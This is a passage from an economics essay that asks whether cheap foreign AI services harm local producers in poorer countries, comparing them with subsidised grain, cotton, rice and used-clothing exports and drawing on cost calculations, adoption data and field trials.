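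Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn between them, so they have less revenue to cover the cost of training. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can cover the shortfall with income from shopping, games and advertising. Canada's dairy farmers similarly used profitable domestic sales to pay for their cattle, though the Canadian government had fixed the domestic price.

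### The free years in India

The long free offers in India are the clearest candidates for sales below marginal cost. From July 2025, Airtel customers could claim a free year of Perplexity Pro, which had a list price of 17,000 rupees, about $200. From the end of October, Google gave customers of Reliance Jio, India's largest operator, 18 months of its AI Pro plan, worth 35,100 rupees at list price. Customers had to stay on a qualifying 5G plan, and the offer was at first limited to 18- to 25-year-olds. OpenAI's free year of ChatGPT Go, worth 4,788 rupees at 399 rupees a month, began in November 2025 and did not require a phone contract.

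Perplexity's first free one-year subscriptions ended in July 2026, and Google's start to expire in the spring of 2027. Users who keep ChatGPT Go now pay the same monthly price OpenAI charged before the offer. That looks more like a long trial than predatory pricing, in which the seller raises prices after its rivals have gone, but a year is a short time to judge.

Some money came in during the free periods. OpenAI has tested advertisements in the Go plan, and Jio customers who stay on a more expensive phone plan to keep Gemini pay Jio more. If an operator passed part of that money on to the AI company, the service's price was above zero, even though users were not charged for it separately.

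A trial can also pay for itself later. If one user in ten keeps ChatGPT Go for two years after the free year, each free account brings in an average of about 960 rupees, or $11. The offer makes commercial sense if that is more than the average cost per account of providing the free year and serving those who stay. This is plausible because many people who claim a free plan hardly use it.

The ordinary Indian price of ChatGPT Go may be easier to attack as dumping than the free year. OpenAI charged $8 a month when it launched the plan in the United States in January 2026, and the Indian price is less than $5. That gives a dumping margin of at least 60 per cent on the home-price test, even if both prices cover the cost of serving a user.

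### Help from governments

Government support for AI rarely works like a farm export subsidy, which in its simplest form pays the exporter for each tonne shipped abroad. Such a subsidy makes the crop cheaper for foreigners than for buyers at home.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is the nearest American equivalent because its support depends on exporting. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications for foreign buyers. The packages that officials select get priority for federal loans, guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk. This project financing contains a subsidy only to the extent that its terms are better than a commercial lender would offer. WTO rules on goods treat export guarantees as subsidies when the fees do not cover the scheme's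 long-run costs.

Under the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure, Chinese state banks lend to governments that buy networks and data centres from Chinese companies. In 2018, for example, the Export-Import Bank of China agreed to lend Nigeria $328 million for a national network built by Huawei.

Cheap credit of this kind can be worth a lot. A government that borrows $100 million for ten years at 2 per cent, when the market rate is 7 per cent, saves $5 million a year. Those savings are worth about $35 million today, which amounts to a 35 per cent discount on the equipment. This is close to a farm export subsidy in both purpose and size. But the discount applies to cables and servers, and the buying government is unlikely to complain because it asked for the discount. A company selling chatbot subscriptions in Lagos from a data centre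 in Virginia gets nothing from either programme.

Such a company does benefit from cheap land, power and tax breaks at home, but these help its domestic customers as much as its foreign ones. They also seem fairly small. Northern Virginia's 6 per cent sales tax does not apply to equipment in qualifying data centres. Servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, on Epoch AI's figures, so the exemption saves roughly 4 per cent. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some Chinese local governments had cut power bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. Running costs are about a tenth of the total, so that saves perhaps 5 per cent, and Chinese chips need more power to begin with.

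Governments also own shares in AI companies. Singapore's state investment fund GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX also took part. Both invested alongside private funds, and an investment on terms that private investors also accept does not normally count as a subsidy. This would be different if a state fund bought shares at a price that private investors had refused to pay.

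## What cheap farm goods and used clothing did to local producers

The comparison of AI with subsidised grain depends on the grain having ruined farmers. Subsidised cotton and donated clothes are also blamed for ruining local producers. Researchers have tried to measure the damage in several of these cases. Local producers usually did lose, but some of the best-known estimates include losses that had other causes, or were calculated by assuming the effect they report.

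### How a subsidy lowers prices abroad

Suppose American farmers grow a fifth of the world's cotton, and their government starts paying them a bonus on every pound. Some land that was not worth planting at the market price now is, and American output grows by a quarter. World supply is then 5 per cent larger. Textile mills will not buy the extra cotton at the old price, so the price falls until mills use more and farmers plant less. As a rough rule,

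fall in world price (%) = extra supply (%) ÷ (demand response + supply response)

where the responses are the percentages by which purchases rise and world supply shrinks when the price falls by 1 per cent. If they are 0.3 and 0.2, the price falls by 10 per cent. If both are 0.5, it falls by 5 per cent. Much of the disagreement about the harm from farm subsidies is really about these two numbers. Both tend to be larger over ten years than over one, so the effect on price should shrink with time.

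The form of the subsidy also affects how much farmers grow. A payment based on what a farm grew decades ago adds little to output, because the farmer receives it whatever they plant. Payments that rise when prices fall add more, since they leave farmers much less reason to cut back in a glut. Before 1996, American maize farmers often had to limit their planting to qualify for support, which held output down. The 1996 farm law removed most of those limits (Ahmed 2018, *U.S. Corn Exports to Mexico and the North American Free Trade Agreement*).

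Murphy and Hansen-Kuhn argue that subsidies only partly explain why American crops sell below cost. The subsidies are too small to account for the whole gap between cost and price, and they don't track its size closely enough. Farmers also keep planting at a loss for years, partly because land and machinery are hard to sell and no single farm can raise prices by growing less. These explanations seem right to me. They also blame the four companies that dominate the grain trade, which is less convincing. Powerful buyers can push down what farmers receive, but a trader with power over foreign customers would want a higher export price, and dumping depends on the export price.

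### What IATP's dumping rates measure

IATP's rate, the percentage by which the export price falls short of full cost, has varied a great deal between crops and years.

| Crop | Average, 1997–2005 | 2015 | 2017 | Average, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 36% | 32% | 38% | 27% |
| Maize | 19% | 12% | 9% | 10% |
| Rice | 16% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Soybeans | 12% | 10% | 4% | n/a |
| Cotton | 38% | n/a | 12% | n/a |

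American exporters have sold maize to Mexico at an average of 14 per cent below cost since September 2023, according to the latest estimate, reported in Truthdig's *The U.S. Is Dumping More Than Tariffs on Mexico* in January 2025.

Maize dumping stopped from 2007 to 2013 and again in 2021 and 2022. IATP attributes the first pause to ethanol demand, the financial crisis and a drought, and the second to the pandemic and Russia's war in Ukraine. The United States kept its farm support in both periods. The dumping rate seems to follow the world price much more closely than American policy, so a fall in the rate is poor evidence that a government has ended a harmful policy.

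IATP's measure of cost may also be too high. Because it includes farmers' own land and labour, a farm can pay all its bills and still count as selling below cost. Wise reports that, on the US government's figures, the main subsidised crops made a net loss in 33 of 40 years when subsidies are left out, and in 25 when they are counted. Some farm families cover such losses with income from other jobs, but if all the losses were in cash, it is hard to see why American farmers kept planting so much.

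### Mexican maize

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, opened Mexico to American crops. Wise (2010), in *Agricultural Dumping Under NAFTA*, estimated that below-cost American exports cost Mexican producers $12.8 billion between 1997 and 2005, in 2000 dollars. Maize farmers accounted for $6.6 billion of the estimated loss, and the rest fell on producers of soybeans, wheat, rice, cotton, beef, pork and poultry.

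To get the maize figure, Wise assumes that the average dumping rate of 19 per cent lowered the Mexican price by the same percentage. Farmers received $162 a tonne, so the price without dumping would have been $200, a difference of $38. Mexico grew about 19.3 million tonnes a year, which brings the total over nine years to $6.6 billion.

IATP has no dumping rates for meat, so Wise estimated how much American livestock farmers saved by buying feed below cost, and treated the saving as a dumping margin of 5 to 10 per cent. Only Mexican producers who did not use imported feed count as losers, because those who bought American feed got the same discount as their American competitors.

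This calculation assumes that if American export prices had covered full cost, Mexican prices would have risen by the same proportion and Mexican farmers would have grown as much as before. Wise argues in *Who pays for agricultural dumping?* that the American price set the Mexican one because Mexico bought almost all its imported grain from the United States. Holding output fixed makes the estimated loss slightly too small, because farmers would also have gained from growing more at the higher price.

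A larger problem is that no simple policy would have closed the 19 per cent gap. American export prices would have had to rise by 23 per cent, and ending subsidies might have raised them by much less. Ahmed cites a study that found American maize subsidies had only a limited effect on the price Mexican farmers received. The calculation also counts every tonne grown, though many small farmers eat some of their own maize and lose no income on it when the price falls.

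Real maize prices in Mexico fell by 66 per cent between the early 1990s and 2005, mostly for reasons other than dumping, though accounts of dumping often cite this fall alongside the $6.6 billion. If dumping lowered the 2005 price by 19 per cent, as Wise assumes, the price would still have fallen by 58 per cent without it. Before NAFTA, Mexico's government supported the price at nearly double the world level, and it phased out that support between 1994 and 1999. Ahmed cites research by Alejandro Nadal, who found that real prices had already dropped 20 per cent between 1990 and 1993, as the government cut its price guarantees.

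Mexico's government could also have protected maize farmers more than it did. NAFTA let it charge a tariff on maize imports above a quota, starting at more than 200 per cent in 1994 and falling to zero by 2008. Imports exceeded the quota in every year but 1997, and the government let the extra maize in at little or no duty, mainly to keep tortillas cheap.

### Why Mexico's maize harvest grew

Mexico's maize harvest grew by about 50 per cent between the early 1990s and 2006–08, which suggests that cheap imports did not ruin maize farming there. One reason is that American farmers grow mostly yellow maize, which Mexico feeds to animals, while 87 per cent of Mexico's crop in 2016 was white maize, mostly for tortillas and other food. Mexicans kept buying white maize, though its price fell.

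Yellow maize imports met a demand for livestock feed that had hardly existed before. Mexico lifted a ban on feeding maize to livestock in the early 1990s, and its consumption of beef, pork and poultry rose by 141 per cent between 1990 and 2008. Imports rose from 7 per cent to about 30 per cent of the maize Mexico used, but much of the increase went to animals that had never been fed Mexican maize.

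Wise offers two more explanations in a 2011 article. Some small farmers grew more maize to eat because they could no longer earn enough by selling it. The government also paid farmers to keep farming. Direct payments came to at least $20 billion between 1994 and 2009, according to the Wilson Center's *Subsidizing Inequality*. Procampo, the main programme, paid small maize farmers an average of 858 pesos, compared with an estimated 958 pesos lost to dumping, but it missed most of the poorest farmers.

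Maize farmers may have fared badly even though the harvest grew. Wise reports that an estimated 2.3 million people left Mexican agriculture, though the estimate does not separate the effect of dumping from other changes. Even so, it suggests that output is a poor measure of harm to producers. A country could likewise do more bookkeeping than before with far fewer bookkeepers, or with the same number earning less.

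Wheat did worse than maize. Imported wheat is a direct substitute for local wheat, and the Mexican harvest fell 5 per cent by 2006–08 and another 16 per cent by 2018–20. Rice output fell by a quarter by 2006–08.

### West African cotton

Cotton farmers in Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali export almost all their crop and compete with American cotton on the world market. American subsidies lower the price they get even if no American cotton enters their countries, so a tariff in Mali would not help its cotton farmers. Their position is closer to that of Nairobi's transcribers, who also sell abroad, than to that of Delhi's coaching institutes.

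The economists Julian Alston, Daniel Sumner and Henrich Brunke simulated the removal of American cotton subsidies in a 2007 study for Oxfam America, which was campaigning against them. Their model resembles the rule above, with a range of assumptions about how strongly buyers and growers respond to price. They estimated that without the subsidies, the world price would be 6 to 14 per cent higher and West African farmers' income from cotton would rise by 8 to 20 per cent. Income rises by a larger percentage than the price because the cost of seed, fertiliser and pesticide stays the same. A farmer who sells $100 of cotton and spends $40 on growing it earns $60. If the price rises by 10 per cent, the same crop sells for $110 and the farmer earns $70, or 17 per cent more.

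The National Cotton Council, which represents the American industry, objected that the study exaggerated the subsidies' effect on the world price. Other models do give smaller numbers, and one from Texas Tech University put the price increase from ending the subsidies at around 2 per cent. Sumner's earlier work for Brazil's WTO challenge to the subsidies had put it at about 12 per cent for 1999 to 2002, when prices were low and payments large. The estimates differ partly because they cover different years and partly because farmers in other countries replace the lost American crop more quickly in some models than in others.

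John Baffes, an economist at the World Bank, argued in 2007 that the region's governments could do more for its farmers than the United States could. In much of West Africa, a single company linked to the state bought the whole crop and set the price. A farmer who receives half the export price would earn 20 per cent more if the company paid 60 per cent, a larger gain than the highest estimate for ending the subsidies. The exchange rate mattered too, because the four countries' currencies are tied to the euro and cotton sells in dollars. The euro rose from about $0.90 at the start of 2002 to more than $1.30 at the end of 2004, which cut the local value of a dollar of cotton by around 30 per cent.

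Both arguments can be true. American subsidies probably lowered the price some very poor farmers got for their crop by several per cent, and those farmers' own governments and currencies may have cost them more.

### Haiti's rice

In 1995, Haiti cut its tariff on rice to 3 per cent under an economic programme backed by the International Monetary Fund. Most accounts put the earlier rate at 35 per cent, but some put it at 50, and I would not treat the question as settled. Rice priced at $100 at the port would have cost a Haitian importer $135 or $150 before the cut and $103 after it. That is a fall of 24 or 31 per cent, and either would be a severe shock to a poor farmer.

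Haiti's rice imports, nearly all of them American, more than doubled over the following decade, and the country now buys most of its rice abroad. Bill Clinton, who had pressed Haiti to open its market when he was US president, told a Senate committee in March 2010 that the policy "was a mistake". He said it may have helped some farmers in Arkansas but had taken away Haiti's capacity to feed itself.

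Clinton's admission does not show how much of the damage the tariff cut caused, though it is often treated as proof. Imports had been climbing since the mid-1980s, when the fall of the Duvalier dictatorship opened the ports to cheap and often smuggled rice. Just before the cut, Haiti was under a military government and an international embargo, so some of the later increase in imports may have been a recovery.

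*Haiti's U.S. Rice Imports* (2016), a US Department of Agriculture report, gives more weight to problems on Haiti's farms, such as low yields, small plots, poor irrigation and a lack of fertiliser and credit, while a growing population was eating more rice. Haiti now imports more rice than its farmers ever grew in a year, so even if imports had wiped out the local crop, most of them would have gone to extra consumption. The department also promotes American rice exports, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation. But low yields and cheap imports can make each other worse, partly because farmers who expect low prices have little reason to repair irrigation canals.

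American dumping probably contributed less to the shock than Haiti's own tariff cut. IATP put the average dumping rate for rice from 1997 to 2005 at 16 per cent. At that rate, rice that landed for $100 would have landed for about $119 if exporters had charged full cost. Dumping therefore lowered the price after tariff by around $20, while the tariff cut lowered it by at least $32. Haiti's farmers would have faced much cheaper rice in 1995 even without the dumping.

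### Used clothing

Used clothing is the closest precedent for a nearly free import. Charities in rich countries sell much of the clothing they are given by weight to merchants, who sort, bale and ship it. A shopper in Kampala who buys a used shirt pays for the sorting, shipping and traders' margins, but hardly any of the cost of making it. An African clothing factory has to recover that cost on every shirt it sells.

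The main estimate of the effect comes from the economist Garth Frazer's 2008 paper *Used-Clothing Donations and Apparel Production in Africa*. Frazer estimated that used-clothing imports explain roughly 40 per cent of the fall in African clothing output between 1981 and 2000, and roughly 50 per cent of the fall in clothing jobs. If a country's output fell from 100 to 60, for example, these imports would account for about 16 of the 40 points lost.

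Frazer compared countries over time to see whether those that imported more used clothing produced less clothing themselves. A simple comparison could mislead, because a country whose factories are failing for some other reason will import more clothes of every kind. Frazer therefore used differences in the supply of donated clothes. How many clothes people in Canada or Germany give away depends on their own incomes and habits, and hardly at all on the state of a factory in Zambia. If a country's output still falls when more used clothes arrive because people abroad donated more, the imports are probably the cause.

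Andrew Brooks and David Simon questioned the result in 2012. As the trade in used clothing grew in the 1980s and 1990s, many African governments were also cutting tariffs, devaluing their currencies and ending support for state factories, often as conditions of loans, while cheap new clothes were arriving from Asia. The effects of these changes are hard to separate from those of used clothing. The data are also weak. Official output statistics mostly leave out small tailors, and customs records miss smuggled bales or count clothes that traders later move to a neighbouring country.

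Karen Tranberg Hansen, an anthropologist who studied the trade in Zambia, found tailors who made their living by altering second-hand clothes. Frazer's figures for clothing manufacture exclude such jobs and those of the market traders, so the overall effect on employment could be much smaller than the effect on factories. Several East African governments nonetheless tried to ban the trade in the 2010s.

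Used clothing is an imperfect guide to the effects of AI because its supply depends on how many new clothes rich countries buy and discard. A trader cannot order more size 12 school shirts to meet demand in Lusaka, so local producers can fill the gaps. An AI company can serve more users by running more chips, and it can adapt the service to each of them. If used clothing caused 40 per cent of the decline in clothing output despite its limited supply and poor match to demand, AI services might have a larger effect on local producers.

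### How well the studies show cause

Frazer's study is the best evidence that a very cheap import harmed local producers. Frazer measures output and jobs in many countries and tries to account for the possibility that the decline in local production caused the imports. Given the data, I would not rely on the exact percentages, but even half the estimated effect would be substantial.

The cotton simulation by Alston, Sumner and Brunke is slightly weaker evidence because it calculates the effect from assumed responses rather than observing it. Few economists doubt that extra supply lowers prices, but the size of the drop could be anywhere from a few per cent to the low teens.

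Haiti's imports rose after it cut tariffs, but this is a single case, and the country also had a coup, an embargo and failing irrigation in the same period. It is good evidence that opening a market can hurt farmers who have no means of adapting, but it is hard to tell from it how much of the harm came from American subsidies.

Wise's $12.8 billion is an estimate of how much more Mexico's producers would have received for the same output if prices had covered American costs. It is the weakest evidence of cause, because Wise assumes that dumping lowered Mexican prices. Comparing Mexico's crops tells us more about harm. Wheat farmers, whose product was the same as the import, cut production, while maize farmers, whose product was different, increased it.

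## Which local services AI replaces and which it supports

Two products are substitutes if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it increases that demand. Cheap imported flour is a substitute for a local miller's flour and a complement to a local baker's work.

AI can both replace and support the same worker. In the invented country where 400 firms buy bookkeeping at $60 a month, suppose a free AI tool halves the time a bookkeeper spends on each client. If demand and bookkeepers' willingness to work stay the same, the price falls to $28 and 720 firms buy. Those 720 clients take as much time as 360 did before, so bookkeepers work a tenth less in total, and they earn $56 for the same amount of work that used to earn them $60. They end up slightly worse off, though nearly twice as many firms now keep proper accounts.

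Bookkeepers without the tool would lose every client once the foreign AI service arrived at $20. Those with the tool can take on clients for as little as $10, and they keep 400 of the 800 firms that buy at the new price.

### What one customer query costs

An employer saves money by replacing a worker when AI's full cost per completed task is lower than the cost of paying a person to do it. Let a be the price of one attempt by the AI, c the cost of checking it, f the extra cost of putting a failure right, and p the share of tasks the AI completes. Then

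AI cost per completed task = (a + c + (1 − p) × f) ÷ p

The division by p is there because the employer pays for failed attempts too, and then pays a person to do the task anyway.

American customer service staff earned a median of $20.59 an hour in May 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A call-centre agent in Manila earns very roughly 25,000 pesos a month, or $2.70 an hour. If an agent handles four bank customers' queries in a paid hour, the wage cost is $5.15 a query in the United States and 67 cents in Manila. An American bank that sends the work to Manila pays more than 67 cents, because the outsourcing company has to cover its offices, managers and profit. At a plausible rate of $10 an hour, the bank pays $2.50 a query.

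Intercom, an American customer service software company, charged 99 cents in 2025 for each query its AI agent resolved. A company with its own engineers can pay an AI developer by the token instead. Suppose a query uses 50,000 input tokens, mostly because the model processes its instructions and the conversation again at every turn, and 2,000 output tokens. That costs 12 cents at Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices. Suppose also that the AI completes 60% of queries, that checking costs 5 cents a query, and that each failure wastes 15 cents of somebody's time.

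| Who handles the query | Cost per completed query |
|---|---|
| American employee, wages only | $5.15 |
| Manila agent, at the outsourcing company's rate | $2.50 |
| Intercom's AI agent, with checking and failures | $1.17 |
| Manila agent, wages only | $0.67 |
| The company's own system on Sonnet 5.5, before set-up costs | $0.38 |

An American bank would save money with either Intercom or its own AI system, even if it already outsources to Manila. A Philippine phone company that employs its own agents would lose money with Intercom. It could save 29 cents a query by building its own system, but if maintenance costs $3,000 a month, it would need about 17,000 queries a month to break even, the workload of 27 agents. An American company would break even at about 1,050 queries a month, the workload of fewer than two agents.

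Low wages delay replacement mainly because a business must be larger before AI pays for itself, and most businesses in poorer countries are small. Low wages also protect exported work less than work for local customers, because foreign clients compare the price of AI with the outsourcing company's rate, which is higher than the wages it pays.

The delay could be short. American agents earn nearly eight times as much as Manila's. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, and if the whole cost of AI fell that fast, it would cover the gap in under ten months. But the company's own system costs 23 cents per query, and only 12 of those cents go to the AI developer. If the model were free, a completed query would still cost 18 cents, and set-up would cost as much as before. The success rate probably matters more. If the AI completes only a quarter of queries,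 perhaps because callers switch between Tagalog and English, the cost per completed query rises from 38 cents to $1.13, and the Manila agent is cheaper again.

Low wages also weaken the case for AI that helps workers. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who found that an AI assistant helped customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, resolve 15 per cent more queries. At the wages above, a gain of that size saves an American employer 67 cents a query and a Manila employer 9 cents. The Manila employer's saving may not cover the price of the assistant.

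### Who uses AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft bases the estimates on usage data from its own software, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. The last column comes from a Chinese summary of Microsoft's next report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

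| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |

The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, a widening that Microsoft stresses, but in relative terms both groups grew by about a quarter in a year. Averages also hide large differences. *SA's AI future is leaving millions behind* (Davison, 2026) reports that 23.1 per cent of working-age people in South Africa used generative AI in early 2026, the highest rate among the African countries Microsoft measured.

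According to the World Bank, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had used ChatGPT by April 2025, against 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, found that income per person strongly predicts how fast use grows. The ChatGPT figures are based on internet addresses, so a person with a phone and a laptop may be counted twice, and they predate OpenAI's free year in India. They also exclude people who are offline. Danish cites UN figures that 94 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries. Together, these figures imply that fewer than two people in a thousand in low-income countries were using ChatGPT.

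At that level, AI cannot have replaced much of what local firms sell to local people. Middle-income countries, by contrast, produced more than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025).

Firms mostly use AI to help their staff. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. On average, 20 per cent had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34 per cent in the United States. Only 10 per cent used agents or automated whole processes with AI, compared with 24 per cent of American firms. This gap is widest among firms with 20 or more workers, at 14 per cent against 42 per cent. These figures fit the call-centre calculation, since large American firms have the most to gain from replacing staff.

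Small and old-fashioned firms can be early users of AI. In Nigeria, 21 per cent of firms that keep their records mainly by hand use AI in some form, usually a chatbot on a phone. But the survey misses most of the people whom cheap AI might hurt. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 per cent of workers work in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves.

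Researchers also compare the tasks in each job with what AI can do, to estimate which jobs it could do in principle. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) reports that 4.5 per cent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, and that the share in rich countries is over three times as high. These estimates ignore wages, so they probably overstate how soon AI will replace people in poorer countries.

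### Tutoring and translation

Coaching for a written exam needs no licence and no physical presence, and the syllabus is public. A student with a phone and good English or Hindi can replace much of it with AI. A nine-year-old is harder to teach remotely, partly because someone has to keep the child at the table, and parents may be paying for that supervision as much as for the lessons. In many middle-income countries, more than half of teachers say they use AI themselves, according to the World Bank's *From predictions to practice*.

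Translators have even less to protect them. They receive and deliver their work as text, and only some documents, such as those for courts and embassies, require a licensed translator. Their main protection is the language they work in. Even the largest models do far worse in African languages than in English or French, so a translator in Abidjan who works between French and English is much more exposed than one in Kano who works between English and Hausa.

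That protection may not last. Microsoft thinks better performance in local languages is one reason for the recent surge in AI use in Asia. In Japan, use rose more than three times as fast as the world average in early 2026, after models improved sharply on Japanese professional exams. The Hausa translator may be safe for longer because a company that adapted a model to Hausa might not earn its money back, but a local firm could adapt one more cheaply. The World Bank cites a small model, adapted to the task, that beat a much larger one at detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter.

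### Bookkeeping and software

Bookkeeping is partly the work of collecting records. A shop that takes cash and keeps paper receipts has to photograph them before an AI model can help, whereas a local bookkeeper will collect them and may also know the tax inspector. The owner also has to decide whether to trust a foreign service with bank statements, though many owners already run their businesses through foreign messaging apps. Many countries require a licensed auditor to sign larger companies' accounts, which protects auditors but does little for the clerks who enter the figures.

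Software looks like the easiest service to replace, because code is the same in Nairobi as in California, no licence is needed, and AI models are very good at writing it. But demand for software may also respond most to a lower price, because almost every business could use more of it. Microsoft reports that American employment of software developers rose by 8.5 per cent in 2025 to about 2.2 million, and that in March 2026 it was about 4 per cent higher than a year earlier. Microsoft sells AI coding tools and has an interest in this conclusion, but the employment figures come from official statistics.

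Much of the new software industry in poorer countries depends on cheap AI. The World Bank classified about 3,600 AI start-ups there and found that 72 per cent adapt existing technology into products for other businesses. Another 12 per cent do so for consumers. Fewer than 1 per cent say they work on advancing AI itself, for example by building large general models. A duty on foreign AI services would raise costs for most of these firms. However, the foreign suppliers they rely on can still take their customers by offering free chatbots.

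### Legal and medical advice

Licensing rules stop AI from representing clients in court or prescribing drugs, but not from answering people's questions before they see a lawyer or doctor. A tenant in Kampala can ask a chatbot whether an eviction notice is valid. If the tenant could never have afforded a lawyer, this takes no work from lawyers. AI does replace lawyers' work when it drafts contracts and letters that small companies would otherwise pay for.

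Law firms can use the same tools. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) draws on 2023 interviews with 27 people at 21 small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses that used generative AI. Seven of the 27 worked for one legal-services firm. The researchers chose only businesses that used AI, so the interviews cannot show how common such use was.

In medicine, someone usually has to touch the patient or take a sample, and conditions in the clinic also matter. A screening tool for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took because the clinic's lighting differed from that in its training images. Reliable evidence on medical AI is scarce. The World Bank found that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

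Poor internet access only partly protects local providers from AI competition. A model with up to 10 billion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, can run on a phone or laptop without a connection. Nuru, a phone app that diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf, works in fields with no signal and has proved more accurate than government farm advisers. Ask Viamo Anything answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so its users don't need a smartphone or the ability to read.

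### Trials with small businesses

Several experiments have tested what happens when people in poorer countries get AI tools. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either access to an AI business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4 or a standard business guide. The trial ran for five months.

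On average, the adviser had no statistically detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were already doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while those who were doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent, according to the latest version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for either figure.

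Accounts differ on why the AI adviser helped successful owners more than weaker ones. The World Bank writes that successful owners questioned the adviser more closely and got more tailored advice. The researchers' latest abstract attributes the difference to which advice owners chose to follow, and reports no sign that the two groups asked different questions or received different answers. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis, Clarke and colleagues add that weaker owners lacked the judgement to filter out generic or misleading suggestions. On either account, cheap AI advice complements business skill, and a weak firm could lose by adopting it.

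Other trials reported by the World Bank suggest that some of this skill can be taught. In Czechia, a programme that combined training, exposure to various AI tools and learning from other firms raised AI adoption by 26 per cent and helped firms grow. In a study of start-ups from middle- and high-income countries, firms that learned how others had used AI successfully adopted it 44 per cent more and almost doubled their revenue. These start-ups had won places in an accelerator programme, so they are likely to resemble the stronger Kenyan owners, and an ordinary shop should expect smaller gains.

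### Trials in schools and clinics

In 2024, a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone tested a six-week after-school programme for secondary students in Benin City, Nigeria. Students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot while teachers guided the sessions. Their English scores were 0.23 standard deviations above those of students without the programme, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The comparison students got no extra lessons, so the gain combines the effects of the chatbot and of extra supervised study, and we cannot tell from the trial whether a human tutor would have done better.

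A trial in Ghana comes closer to testing teaching without a teacher. Students used Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message and costs about $5 per student to run, and their scores rose by roughly a year's worth of learning. Local private tutors would struggle to match that price, but the children practised at school at set times, and a family using an app at home would have to arrange that itself.

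Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Their 2025 study covered almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, with about half the clinicians using the tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries. OpenAI supplied the model and helped write the study, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

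Pregnant women in Kenya can text questions to PROMPTS, a service that answers using a Swahili model adapted from one released by Meta. In a trial across 40 health facilities, women with access to the service learned more and sought care more often, so it seems to have sent patients towards local clinics.

All of these trials gave people AI where no human provider was available or where one was in charge. They are good evidence that AI can support local providers, but they provide little evidence about replacement because none of them included providers who lose customers to AI, such as tutors whose students switch to a free chatbot.

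### Cheng's development ladder

AI's effect on exported office work is easier to see, and the most developed argument that AI will hurt poorer countries is about this work. Cheng's argument starts with South Korea, whose annual income per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020. Korea exported textiles in the 1960s, then moved to heavy industry in the 1970s and later to electronics. At each step its workers cost far less than their foreign competitors, and the industry's profits and know-how helped the country take the next step.

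Countries that start industrializing today find it harder to attract factory work, because factories need fewer workers and more machinery than they used to. Kenya, Rwanda and others have tried to skip manufacturing and sell digital services instead. Cheng estimates that this remote work pays two to four times as much as manufacturing, in better conditions.

Cheng fears that AI will close this route in three ways. It may take over digital services before newcomers are established. It may also raise the amount of capital a factory needs, so that cheap labour no longer attracts manufacturers. And if export industries employ fewer people, fewer workers will learn skills there and take them to other firms.

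A garment worker earning $3 a day can compete with an American earning $150 because of the difference in wages, but a low wage is an advantage only over other people. If AI does the work for less than either of them, the American employer has no reason to hire in either country.

How soon that happens depends on the cost of a completed task. Cheng writes that the marginal cost of AI workers is close to zero. That is nearly true of the tokens in a customer query, but not of checking, failures and set-up. Even so, on the call-centre figures, an American bank already saves more than half by moving a query from Manila to Intercom's AI agent. The first step of Cheng's argument looks sound for simple, written work in English. He accepts that it is too early for firm evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing, and the forecast he cites, that Bangladesh could lose up to 60 per cent of its garment jobs,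 covers another 15 years.

### Hiring, revenue and pay

India's technology and outsourcing industry employed about 5.8 million people and had about $283 billion of revenue in the year to March 2025, according to its trade association, Nasscom. It added around 126,000 jobs that year, an increase of about 2 per cent, while revenue grew by about 5 per cent. The industry therefore needed fewer new workers for each extra dollar of revenue than it once did.

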